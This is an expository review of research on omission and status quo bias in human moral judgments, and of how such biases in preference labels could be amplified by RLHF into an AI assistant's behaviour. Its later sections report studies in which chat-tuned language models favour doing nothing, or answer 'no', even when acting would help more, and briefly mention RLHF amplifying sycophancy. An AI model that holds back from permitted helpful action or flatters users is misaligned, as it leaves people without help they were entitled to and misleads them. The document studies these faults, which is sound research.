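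The other doubt was that people in the early experiments saw the act and the omission together, which may have prompted them to invent a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore showed 313 Americans only one version of each of Spranca's stories. In one story, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it, and the opponent spends the night with a stomach ache.

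Participants judged the recommendation more immoral than the silence, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around the average.) They also thought the recommendation had done more to cause the harm. But they expected more regret after the silence than after the recommendation, although researchers had often explained omission bias by saying that people avoid actions they might regret. Regret may explain Henry's bad feeling about his shares better than it explains moral judgments of John.

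*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* combines 21 samples from 13 articles. The pooled effect is g = 0.45, where g is a difference in standard deviations, slightly corrected for sample size. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be slight or large. The effect is stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests, but not all, suggested that journals had published more positive results than negative ones, and the effect survived most adjustments for this. The estimate also depends on the pooling method, since Yeung's earlier *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* reported 0.80 from the same number of samples and articles.

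Research on wording suggests how much such an estimate can shrink. In a well-known problem, a disease will kill 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. When researchers said that 200 people "will be saved" under the certain programme, 72% chose it. When they said that 400 "will die", which is the same outcome, 22% did. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. It found an average effect of 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after allowing for unpublished results. There is far less research on omission bias, but if its estimate of 0.45 shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.20.

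The table puts these figures in more concrete terms, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. The second column is based on drawing one person who judged the act and one who judged the omission. The third is based on a case in which half of people would condemn the omission.

| Effect size | Chance that the person judging the act is harsher | Share who would condemn the act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 50% | 50% |
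| 0.14 (bottom of the range for omission bias) | 54% | 56% |
| 0.22 (wording, corrected) | 56% | 59% |
| 0.45 (omission bias, pooled) | 62% | 67% |
| 0.50 (wording, uncorrected) | 64% | 69% |
| 0.77 (top of the range for omission bias) | 71% | 78% |

An average of 0.45 could come from a minority of people with a strong bias. It would be about the same if a quarter of people judged acts 1.8 standard deviations more harshly than omissions and the rest saw no difference. The evidence somewhat supports this. Ritov and Baron believed that most people in their vaccination studies and in Spranca's showed no bias, and that a substantial minority produced the effect. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, found a similar division in a game played for money, where players could fine someone who took money from another player and also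 those who declined to restore it. A substantial minority preferred to fine the taker, while many others thought it equally fair to punish both.

### What makes the lean grow or shrink

When people judge both an act and the matching omission, the order affects their answers. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, had 151 students rate 12 offences, each committed once by acting and once by failing to act. The students judged omissions less wrong for 11 of the 12, and the gap for marijuana use was borderline. For theft, the average rating was 10 for the act and 5 for the omission, on a scale where 10 stood for an assault with a lead pipe. Students who judged the omission first showed the effect for all 12 offences, but students who judged the act first showed none for four of them, including littering and euthanasia. Perhaps people find it harder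 to excuse an omission when they have just condemned the matching act.

Showing options side by side can also change how much weight people give each consideration. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked 500 people across three studies to weigh cancer treatments that saved more patients against treatments that caused less suffering. People gave more weight to survival when they saw two treatments together than when they saw them one after the other. The studies did not test omission bias, but they suggest that labels from side-by-side comparisons might favour inaction less than single ratings would, because the number of people harmed by doing nothing is easier to weigh beside another number.

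In another study, Ritov and Baron found that people favoured action over inaction when they saw the decision-maker as responsible for those affected. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* also found some evidence that the effect varies with responsibility, the kind of outcome and whether people judge themselves or others, but it covers too few studies to be sure. The average from stories about tennis players and eyewitnesses may therefore overstate the bias towards inaction in labels about an assistant in charge of a firm's bills, and those labels could even favour action.

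Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* found that people always judged an act worse than an omission when the act led to the worse of two outcomes, but that the gap narrowed or reversed when the act led to the better one. An annotator who knows that an action turned out well may therefore judge it more generously than one who has to judge it in advance.

Small changes to a description can also move people a long way. In the second vaccination experiment, Ritov and Baron asked students for the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. The disease killed 10 in 10,000 in every version:

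| What the description added | Highest death rate accepted, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Deaths happen because the vaccine sometimes fails to protect | 7.1 |
| Nothing | 5.5 |
| Only some children are vulnerable to the vaccine, and no test can identify them | 4.4 |
| The same, with a body chemical named as the cause | 3.2 |

The last two additions should not affect the decision, because the overall risk is the same and parents cannot find out more. They remind people that there is something they do not know, and Ritov and Baron think this makes people want to find out before they act, even when they can't. The invented invoice also leaves people with something they can't find out, because nobody can check the bank details in time. A developer who includes such a detail to make a scenario realistic may also push annotators towards "do nothing". The students' sensitivity to these additions supports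 the view that people construct much of their answer from the description, although the students already leaned towards doing nothing before the researchers added anything.

### Dilemmas in which the better outcome requires acting

Much of the research on moral judgment uses dilemmas like the trolley problem, where saving more people means pulling a lever. Someone who refuses to pull it may be following a rule against killing or may prefer to do nothing, but the recorded answer is the same.

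Baron and Goodwin examine a 2017 model by Gawronski and colleagues that tries to separate the two motives. The model supposes that an answer can arise in three ways. With probability C, a person goes by the consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, they follow the moral rule. If neither decides the matter, they choose inaction with probability I, where 0.5 means no lean either way. In the trolley problem, consequences favour acting and the rule forbids it, so the share who refuse to act is

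(1 − C) × N + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I

Suppose C is 0.3 in two groups of people. One group cares about the rule (N = 0.4) and leans slightly towards inaction (I = 0.6), while the other ignores the rule (N = 0) and leans strongly towards inaction (I = 0.76). In both groups, 53% refuse to pull the lever, so a reward model trained only on their answers to the trolley problem would learn the same thing from both.

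The remedy is to add cases in which the rule requires action, such as a lifeguard who can easily reach a drowning swimmer. Consequences and duty both favour acting, so the share who do nothing is (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I. That gives 25% in the first group and 53% in the second. The estimate depends on whether the researchers sorted the cases correctly. If an annotator chooses inaction because they think the lifeguard faces a risk the researchers did not intend, the model will count that judgment about consequences as a bias towards inaction.

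Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, used paired action and omission versions of moral dilemmas. In the action version of their trolley problem, the participant decides whether to divert the trolley away from five workers and towards one. In the omission version, a friend is about to divert it and the participant decides whether to stop the friend, so doing nothing saves the five. In their second study, 100 people weighed a relative's life against the good of a larger group, and they chose the group more often when that required no action.

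Their first study suggests that haste may reduce the reluctance to act. Participants who had to memorise a complicated pattern of dots while deciding were more willing to sacrifice the one worker in the action version, but the task made no difference in the omission version. Zheng and colleagues think that people hold back from pulling the lever partly because they stop to consider their own responsibility. If that holds for annotators, hurried ones might lean towards inaction less than careful ones. But the study had only 102 participants, and the omission version changes more than the default. It adds a friend who takes responsibility for the death, and the participant would have to overpower them to prevent the death.

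In the Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, visitors chose between two crashes involving a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other. The designers varied who would die in each, which let them estimate the preference for inaction separately from the preference for saving particular people. Across about 40 million decisions, people slightly preferred that the car stay on course, but this was the weakest of the nine preferences in the survey, far behind the preference for saving more lives. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and seeing the two crashes side by side may have helped them pay attention to how many people would die. Still, this is the largest body of human judgments about what a machine should do, and it suggests that the preference for inaction rarely decides a case when the outcomes differ in an important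 way.

### What a lean of this size does to a set of labels

In the experiments on choice, the share of people who chose an option because it was the default was about 11% in Spranca's treatment problem and in Ritov and Baron's everyday choices. It was 17% in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, where the two biases acted together. The table applies both figures to a question about whether an AI system should act, assuming that this share of people choose inaction regardless of what they would otherwise want. The score gaps are calculated with the Bradley–Terry model.

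| Would choose acting if neither option were the default | Recorded with an 11% lean | Recorded with a 17% lean | True score gap in favour of acting | Score gap learned with a 17% lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49% | 46% | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| 75% | 67% | 62% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 85% | 79% | 2.94 | 1.32 |

As in the invoice example, a lean can reverse the majority on a close question. An 11% lean is enough to reverse any majority of up to 56% for acting. Many of the questions developers most want to ask about new behaviour are probably this close.

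On a clear question, the reward model still learns the right answer, but too weakly. At 95% support, the score gap falls by more than half. This estimate may exaggerate the problem, since few people would hesitate because of a default if an assistant could put out a fire. But the results for one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's lopsided questions were close to what the formula predicts. In the neutral version, 86% of students chose a bid of $115,000, and 72% chose it when a competing bid was the status quo.

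Ratings shift in a similar way. If annotators' ratings of harm on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.45 standard deviations moves the average by about 11 points. A harm rated 45 when a system allows it would be rated about 56 when the system causes it, so a developer who forbids anything rated above 50 would forbid the system from causing the harm but not from allowing it.

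None of this applies to comparisons between two written replies, where neither option is to do nothing. The lean matters for agents that can act or hold back, and there it is usually in the same direction. If a developer nearly always describes the system as about to do something, the reward model learns to reward inaction itself.

A bias this small is also easy to miss. Suppose 100 people answer both versions of a scenario, and 18 choose inaction twice while 7 choose action twice, as in the everyday choices of 1992. The difference is 11 points with a margin of error of about 10, so a developer could barely tell it from chance. With 500 people, the margin would fall to about 4 points.

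## Whether people choose the same way when the situation is real

Nearly all the measurements of the two biases come from questionnaires. The students who hesitated over the vaccine knew that no child would fall ill. If people choose differently when the situation is real, a model trained on their answers may reproduce how people fill in questionnaires rather than how they act.

Answers to hypothetical scenarios can differ from real choices in two ways. The overall rate can shift, as when a third of people say they would refuse to act but only a sixth refuse in the real situation. The people who refuse can also be different, so that those who refuse in the hypothetical are not the ones who refuse in reality. A developer who has measured a shift in the overall rate can correct for it, but adjusting the totals doesn't fix the second problem, because each person's answers are still a poor guide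 to what that person would do.

### Five mice and one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a trolley problem with live animals. A student saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse instead. No mouse got a shock, and a second experimenter explained this straight afterwards.

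In the mouse experiment, 192 students faced the cages. One or two weeks earlier, they had read ten trolley-style dilemmas and rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save many. Another 83 students rated the same dilemmas and then read a description of the mouse experiment that ended "Would you press the button?"

| | In the room | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 192 | 83 |
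| Did nothing, leaving the shock to the five mice | 16% | 34% |
| Change in the odds of pressing for each extra point of approval in the ten dilemmas | × 1.35 | × 2.14 |
| Range of multipliers that fits the data | 0.66 to 2.74 | 1.08 to 4.25 |

The odds are the share who press divided by the share who don't. The last row is a 95% range, calculated from the test statistics in the paper.

Students who only read about the mice were twice as likely to do nothing as students who had the cages in front of them, a gap of 18 percentage points, give or take 11. In the Bradley–Terry model, the hypothetical answers give a score gap of 0.66 in favour of redirecting the shock, and the real choices give 1.66. A reward model trained on the hypothetical answers would still prefer redirecting the shock, but with much less confidence than one trained on the real choices.

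Inaction was the default in both the real and the hypothetical situation, so the 16% who did not press in the real one already include anyone held back by reluctance to act. For the share who press to fall from 84% in the real situation to 66% in the hypothetical one, about a fifth of those who would press in the real situation must choose inaction in the hypothetical one. That is a little more than the 17% lean toward the default in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires, and it is in addition to any such lean in the real situation.

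Bostyn and colleagues could only guess why the hypothetical and real choices differed. People who have never faced such a choice may misjudge what they would do, or they may answer a questionnaire partly to look good. Students with more empathy for animals felt worse about the decision but chose the same way as the others, so empathy did not explain the difference.

Bostyn and colleagues called doing nothing the "deontological" choice, one that follows a moral rule against causing harm. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of this way of sorting answers, objects that the experiment never tested why anyone did nothing, and proposes a simpler reading in which people decide the same way in both settings and the setting only changes their threshold for acting. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two readings because it had no matching version in which doing nothing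 would have shocked the single mouse.

There are also reasons to treat the 18-point difference with care. When asked afterwards, students put the chance that no shock would come at 55% on average, although most had felt very uncomfortable and only 12 had been certain the shock was a bluff. Leaving those 12 out did not change the results. Still, pressing a button is easier if you half expect nothing to happen, which could have raised the share who pressed. Bostyn and colleagues also do not report assigning students to the two versions at random.

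### The dispute over prediction

The better-known finding was that answers to the ten dilemmas did not predict what students did in the room. It is based on one multiplier, 2.14, being statistically significant (p = .03) while the other, 1.35, is not (p = .41).

Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that this contrast proves little, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one need not itself be significant. In the table, 2.14 lies well inside the range for the room. When they pooled the two groups and compared the multipliers directly, the difference was not significant (p = .32). Across both groups, students who approved more of sacrificing one to save many were more likely to press the button.

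Evans and Brandt also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis fits the data than another. It was 3.47 in favour of the hypothesis that the dilemmas predict both kinds of choice equally well. But the experiment had only a 46% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference, so they acknowledged that there might be too little data to tell. The shift from 34% to 16% still held in their analysis.

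Bostyn and Roets (2019), replying to several critics, accepted that the test had been missing and favoured the conclusion that there were too few data. They compared the pooling to a company that tests a new cancer drug, finds no effect, adds a few patients who had radiotherapy, and announces that treatment works overall. They also reported their own Bayes factor of 5.11 in favour of the dilemmas predicting choices on paper better than real ones, and concluded that such a difference was about 1.5 times as credible as no difference.

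Dividing one of Bostyn and Roets's two numbers, 5.11 and 3.47, by the other probably does not show which side has more support. The 5.11 seems to come from comparing a difference in one direction with a difference in the other, which assumes that there is a difference. The 3.47 comes from comparing no difference with some difference. Bostyn and Roets also say that neither number is strong enough to decide the matter.

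Reliably detecting the estimated difference between the two links would take a much larger experiment. The estimate is about as large as its own standard error, and a study needs an effect of about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the same design would need nearly eight times as many students, or about 2,200.

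Plunkett and Greene (2019) raised a different objection. The students had rated both options in each dilemma, sacrificing the one and refusing to. When Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, the difference came close to predicting the real choice. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtracting the ratings loses information, since a student who approves strongly of both options gets the same score as one who approves of neither. They added that a small effect would hardly change their conclusion that dilemmas have "little predictive value" for behaviour.

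Students' answers to the dilemmas predicted little about which choice they made in the real situation, but did predict how they felt about it. Among students who pressed, each extra point of approval went with pressing 1.4 seconds sooner. Higher approval also went with less doubt and less discomfort.

### Real shocks for real people

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) used people instead of mice and gave real shocks instead of bluffing. Their two studies had 794 participants. According to Bostyn's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants first answered written dilemmas, including a trolley problem and one about a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout beside a kindergarten.

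Two weeks later each participant entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. If the participant did nothing, two of the three would get a painful but safe shock. To spare them, the participant had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button on that person's shoulder, which sent the shock to that person instead.

This time the written answers did predict behaviour. The paper reports that they predict it "moderately", while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, the questionnaire probably left most of the differences between people unexplained. The sample was four times the size of the group that faced the mice, so the result favours Evans and Brandt's suspicion that the first experiment had missed the link. The distance to the three people made no significant difference in one study, and neither did their gender in the other.

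Participants then watched the shocks happen and faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched. Bostyn adds that knowing someone's first decision "told us nothing" about their second. The switching rate is consistent with this, because if 79% of people pick the more popular option in each round and the rounds are otherwise unrelated, 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 33% of people will switch.

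Unlike people in the kidney study, who sometimes changed their answers to identical pairs, these participants had a reason to change, because some of the people in the chairs had now been hurt and others had not. Most of those who switched wanted to share out the pain. Others gave reasons not covered by the trolley problem or its usual interpretations. One thought the two people together were better off because they had each other, while the third person was alone. Another preferred to leave it to fate and "did not want to be responsible" for choosing a victim, an example of omission bias.

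A described scenario usually leaves out what happened before, so labels can miss how past events would change an annotator's judgment. An annotator may approve of an assistant that delays one supplier's payment in March so that two others are paid on time, but object if the assistant delays the same supplier again in April. An assistant trained only on the March label could learn to delay that supplier's payment every month.

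### When the decision costs money

In the shock experiments, the person deciding had nothing to gain, but participants in *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) could keep more money if they let another person be shocked. Each received £20 and had 20 chances to spend up to £1 on weakening an electric shock to someone they had met. Spending the full pound cancelled the shock. Whatever they kept could grow up to tenfold at the end, to a possible £200. They watched the other person's hand react on a video feed, which was actually a recording.

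Twenty people chose how much real money to keep, knowing that keeping more meant stronger electric shocks for someone else. They kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the task and said what they would do. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. Of 88 others who heard about the task, 74% predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

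The size of this gap is partly an artefact of the written question, which let readers either pay the whole £20 to stop the shocks or keep it all. If two of the 26 readers kept everything and 24 kept nothing, the average is £1.54 and the spread exactly matches the one in the paper. People in the real task could compromise on each of 20 choices, paying 40p on one and 60p on another. Some readers might also have kept a few pounds if the question had let them.

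FeldmanHall and colleagues then added detail to the imagined version in steps. One group read a longer description. Another worked through all 20 decisions on the computer. A third also met the other person and felt a sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. The amount people said they would keep rose at every step, and the last group's amount did not differ detectably from that of the people with real money. With only 15 people in that group, the study could have missed a difference of about £3 in either direction. Even so, much of the gap between what people say they would do and what they do seems to come from how little a short description contains.

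The direction of the gap between imagined and real choices matters for the two biases. In the mouse experiment, people were more passive when the choice was imagined. In the money experiment they were more active, as readers said they would spend money to protect a stranger, while people with real money let shocks through. Answers about imagined scenes therefore do not consistently lean towards inaction. One explanation that fits both results is that people choose the answer that leaves them blameless when the scene is imagined, because they give up nothing by doing so. That answer is to leave the button alone in the mouse experiment and to pay in the money experiment.

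By Colman and colleagues' argument, the £1.53 may still be the better label, since an assistant has no £20 of its own to keep.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) removed the temptation but still used real money. Each of the 301 participants had a $1 bonus. They saw 15 pictures of a trolley heading for some number of other people's bonuses on the main track, with some number on a sidetrack, and could pull a lever to divert it or do nothing. Dickinson then picked groups and scenarios at random and paid out accordingly, so a choice could really destroy strangers' bonuses. The same participants had answered ordinary trolley problems, with lives at stake, four or five years before.

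People who had earlier chosen the smaller loss of life in every hypothetical case were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller loss of money in every real one. The difference fell to 7 points, just short of statistical significance, when Dickinson counted only cases with bonuses on both tracks. Personality measures that had predicted the hypothetical choices did not predict the real ones in the expected way. Similarly, in the mouse experiment, psychopathic traits were associated with approving of sacrifice in hypothetical cases but not with pressing the button.

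The 15 pictures covered every combination of numbers, so they include pairs that swap the numbers between the two tracks, with real bonuses at stake. For example, doing nothing destroys five bonuses when five are on the main track and one is on the sidetrack, but only one when the numbers are reversed. Only about 5% of participants ever let the larger loss happen by leaving the lever alone, while at least 8% pulled it when that destroyed more.

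People seem to have rarely pulled the lever in the three pictures where both tracks held the same number of bonuses. Pulling it saved bonuses in six of the 15 pictures, or 40%, and people pulled it 41% of the time. Dickinson also estimates that an extra bonus on the sidetrack reduced pulling more than an extra one on the main track increased it, and attributes this to the status quo effect. People seem to stick with the default when the options are otherwise equal, but the default seems to matter little when one option clearly loses more. This fits Ritov and Baron's results, which came from evenly matched options.

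The stakes were small, however, and a stranger who lost a $1 bonus was losing a gift. Bostyn and Roets made this objection to Colman and colleagues' experiment, in which participants decided which orphans lost a meal. Nobody would have donated the meals without the experiment, the children were on another continent, and the effect came weeks later. They think inflicting harm in person may work differently from withdrawing a benefit far away. Colman's participants, Dickinson's participants and the students with the mice may therefore have faced different kinds of real choices.

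### What economists have measured

Economists have compared what people say they would do with what they actually do for longer than psychologists have, because governments ask people what they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. The tendency to state a higher amount than one actually pays is called hypothetical bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet pooled experiments that measured both amounts and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that used the same method to ask for real and hypothetical payments. In half of their comparisons, the stated amount was at most 1.35 times the real one, although a few ratios were enormous.

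However, Evans and Brandt cite research suggesting that people make similar decisions about risk, and about taking money now or later, whether the choices are real or hypothetical. They also cite a meta-analysis of 82 studies in which a hypothetical measure of generosity reliably predicted how much people cooperated, whether or not the stakes were real.

The closest match between a survey and real behaviour comes from Switzerland. Some Swiss towns used to vote on each foreign resident's application for citizenship, and voters received a leaflet describing the applicant. In 2015 Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto gave people from the same population descriptions of imaginary applicants. They compared how much each fact, such as country of origin, changed support in the survey and in the old votes. The most accurate version of the survey showed two applicants side by side,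 and its estimates were on average within two percentage points of those from the real votes.

That result is encouraging for preference labels, which also come mostly from side-by-side comparisons. Each shock experiment used essentially one scenario, so it could show whether a person's earlier answers predicted their conduct, but not which features of a behaviour make people prefer it. A reward model has to capture those features, and the Swiss survey got them nearly right. However, the voters were deciding a familiar kind of question from a written description, and the survey respondents read much the same description. An annotator who reads about an assistant signing contracts is judging something that will look quite different when it happens.

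### Judging what a machine does

A more basic difference is that the participants in these experiments, whether students with a button or people with £20, decided what they themselves would do, while annotators usually judge someone else's conduct. Annotators neither shock anyone nor give up money. Białek and colleagues (2019), writing about the mouse experiment, called people in this position "moral backseat drivers".

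So the gap between 34% and 16% may not carry over to labels. If part of it came from students misjudging how they would react under time pressure, people judging a robot at the button would not make that mistake, because they aren't predicting their own reactions. If it came from students giving the answer that looks good, judging a robot might make the gap worse, because disapproving of someone else's choice is even easier. The mouse experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody in it was asked to judge another person or a machine.

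None of the experiments above compared people's ratings of an AI system's behaviour before and after they encountered it, which is the comparison that would bear on labels. The closest was the second round with the human volunteers, who chose again after seeing what their first choice did. Many changed their minds, which is a reason to expect that ratings would change too.

The developer of the bill-paying assistant could test this by asking people who run small firms to rate several described behaviours, such as stopping a scheduled payment when a supplier's bank details change. Half of them would then use the assistant for a month, while it did these things with their bills, and rate the behaviours again. The other half would rate them again after only rereading the descriptions, which would show how much ratings change even when people haven't used the assistant.

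The question should be whether the assistant was right to act. Each behaviour should appear in two versions, one where acting starts it and one where acting stops it, so that a fading dislike of action can be told apart from a growing liking for the outcome.

About 90 people in each half would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the mouse experiment. Detecting a difference half as large would take a little over 300 in each. If ratings moved by a similar amount for every behaviour, the labels collected beforehand would rank the behaviours correctly, and a developer could use them nearly as they are. If people rated the assistant's interventions higher and its inaction lower when the situation was real, that would be evidence that imagined scenarios exaggerate the preference for inaction. The worst result would be for the ranking to change with no pattern, because the labels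 would then have recorded what people thought of the descriptions rather than of the behaviours themselves.

Even a clear result from comparing people's ratings before and after they live with a behaviour for a month would cover only behaviour that is safe to try. Leike and colleagues wanted hypothetical judgments most for outcomes too harmful to allow even once, which can't be tested this way. A developer could test whether ratings stay the same for problems such as late payments and awkward emails, but would have to assume that they do for catastrophes.

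## Whether training passes a preference for inaction on to the model

The usual training method can turn a modest preference for inaction in people's judgments into something close to a fixed rule in the model's behaviour, and it can also make the preference vanish. A developer therefore can't assume that the preference will keep about its original size after training.

### From a lean in the labels to a habit

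In the start version of the invoice scenario, the invoice gets paid only if the assistant acts. Suppose a typical labeller values having the invoice paid v = 0.5 points above leaving it unpaid, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, and adds a bonus of b = 1 to whichever option lets the assistant do nothing.

Without the bonus, a labeller prefers paying with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. The bonus lowers this to σ(0.5 − 1) = σ(−0.5), or 38%. A reward model fitted to many labels made with the bonus scores paying 0.5 points below not paying, as it would if the labellers had no bias and mildly preferred to hold the money.

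The developer then trains the policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats as a constraint, is a constant β multiplied by a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The policy that best balances reward against penalty has a known form:

new probability of a behaviour ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

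When there are only two options, this becomes

odds of acting after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β)

where the gap is the score for acting minus the score for not acting. Suppose the model starts evenly divided, so its odds are 1, and β is 0.1. The new odds are e^(−0.5/0.1) = e^(−5), or about 1 to 148. The system leaves the invoice unpaid 99.3% of the time. Labels without the bonus would have given odds of 148 to 1 in favour of paying. The bonus moved the labels by 24 percentage points and the behaviour by almost 99.

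Most of that difference comes from β:

| β | System pays, labels without the bonus | System pays, labels with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At β = 1, a model that starts out evenly divided reproduces the proportions in the labels. As β falls, it increasingly chooses the majority's option. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and real training stops before it reaches the ideal policy. A strong habit in the starting model also reduces the shift somewhat. If the model originally paid nine times in ten, the biased labels would leave it paying about 6% of the time.

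The bonus in this example is larger than most of the biases measured in people. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's results imply a 59 to 41 split between evenly matched options, which corresponds to b = 0.34. With that value and v = 0.5, the trained system still pays 83% of the time. On a closer question, where 55% of unbiased labels would favour paying, it pays only 19% of the time. A bias of realistic size therefore reverses the system's behaviour on close questions but leaves it mostly intact on clear ones.

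The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns what the labellers were avoiding. If every label comes from the start version, "acting is bad" and "paying is bad" fit the data equally well. A reward model that learned the second rule would train the assistant to cancel scheduled payments. The assistant would then prefer to hold the money in both of the paired frames, so a researcher would find no omission bias, even though omission bias in the labels had led to that preference.

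If the labels cover both versions and the reward model's input identifies the default option, the preference for inaction appears in full. In the stop version, acting cancels a payment the labeller wants, so the gap is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. The trained system chooses inaction in both versions about 99% of the time, compared with about 51% for a labeller who follows the formula.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same mechanism for a different fault, agreeing with a user's false claims. Training pressure can strengthen such a fault but cannot create it, so the learned reward must already favour agreement, as it does if raters favour replies that agree with the user. When training pressure is light, the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing replies score higher on average than replies that correct the user. By the same reasoning, training could strengthen a preference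 for inaction even if labellers don't prefer inaction in every scenario, as long as replies that recommend holding back score slightly higher on average.

Experiments are needed to determine how far training shifts a real system. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which asks how labellers' working conditions affect their choices, reviews earlier research on how models amplify biases in their training data. Image classifiers, for example, can link activities to men or women more strongly than the data do. The size of such effects depends on the model's capacity, the amount of data and the length of training, but it does not steadily rise or fall as data is added.

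### What models advise and what people choose

Lee and colleagues took their definition of omission bias from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compares models with people in four studies.

The first study gave 22 problems to 285 Americans from a representative sample and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to permit medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices. The other nine set a person's own interest against a group's, as in saving water during a drought. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models endorsed doing nothing in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, even where acting might have helped more people, and whether or not acting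 broke a moral rule.

One problem about helping others concerned a job that someone hates but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

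The Bradley–Terry formula can put this on the same scale as the invoice example. If the models' preference for altruism is v and their preference for inaction is b, then σ(v − b) = 0.5 and σ(v + b) = 0.9925, so v and b are both about 2.4. This preference for inaction is about seven times the status quo lean in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students. The estimate is rough because it pools four models and several problems. Still, the models' advice combined strong preferences for altruism and inaction, while people in the same study had little or no lean towards inaction on these problems.

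For the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and found another bias, which was that most of the models tended to answer "no" regardless of which choice that meant. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it.

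This complicates the paired-frame test, because the usual pair of questions makes "no" the inactive answer both times. Adding a second situation, in which the person is already with the roommate and the meeting is about to start, gives four questions:

| Situation | Question | Someone who wants to help | Someone who prefers inaction | Someone who always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
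| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who sees only the first and third questions cannot tell the last two columns apart. The 99.25% result probably doesn't come from a habit of saying "no", since 404 Media gives "do you stay?" as an example of the wording, and the inactive answer to that question is "yes".

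The third study, with 491 participants, moved to everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the researchers asked about a behaviour and then about its opposite, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Dolan reports that the models again showed both biases and the people showed neither.

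In the fourth study, the researchers looked for the source by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1:

- The pretrained version had only learned to predict text. It showed neither bias.
- The chat version had gone through Meta's further training for conversation. It showed both biases strongly.
- Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, showed neither.

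Cheung and colleagues conclude that the evidence "suggests" training for chatbot use introduced the biases. Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's replies "is insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases".

The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one family of models. Chat training combines imitation of good answers, training on preference labels and training to decline harmful requests, and nobody tested the model between these steps. The pretrained version is also a weak control because it was trained to continue text, not to give its own verdict. Its answers may have been close to random, and random answers show no lean in either direction.

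### Whether the models learned it from people

Simply copying people does not seem to explain the models' biases, since the models were more biased than the participants in the first study and had biases in the third that the participants lacked. Centaur is further evidence against copying, because training on millions of human choices should have given it any bias those choices contained, but it showed none. However, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, caution against using models of this kind in place of human participants, so Centaur's answers are not a perfect record of people's answers.

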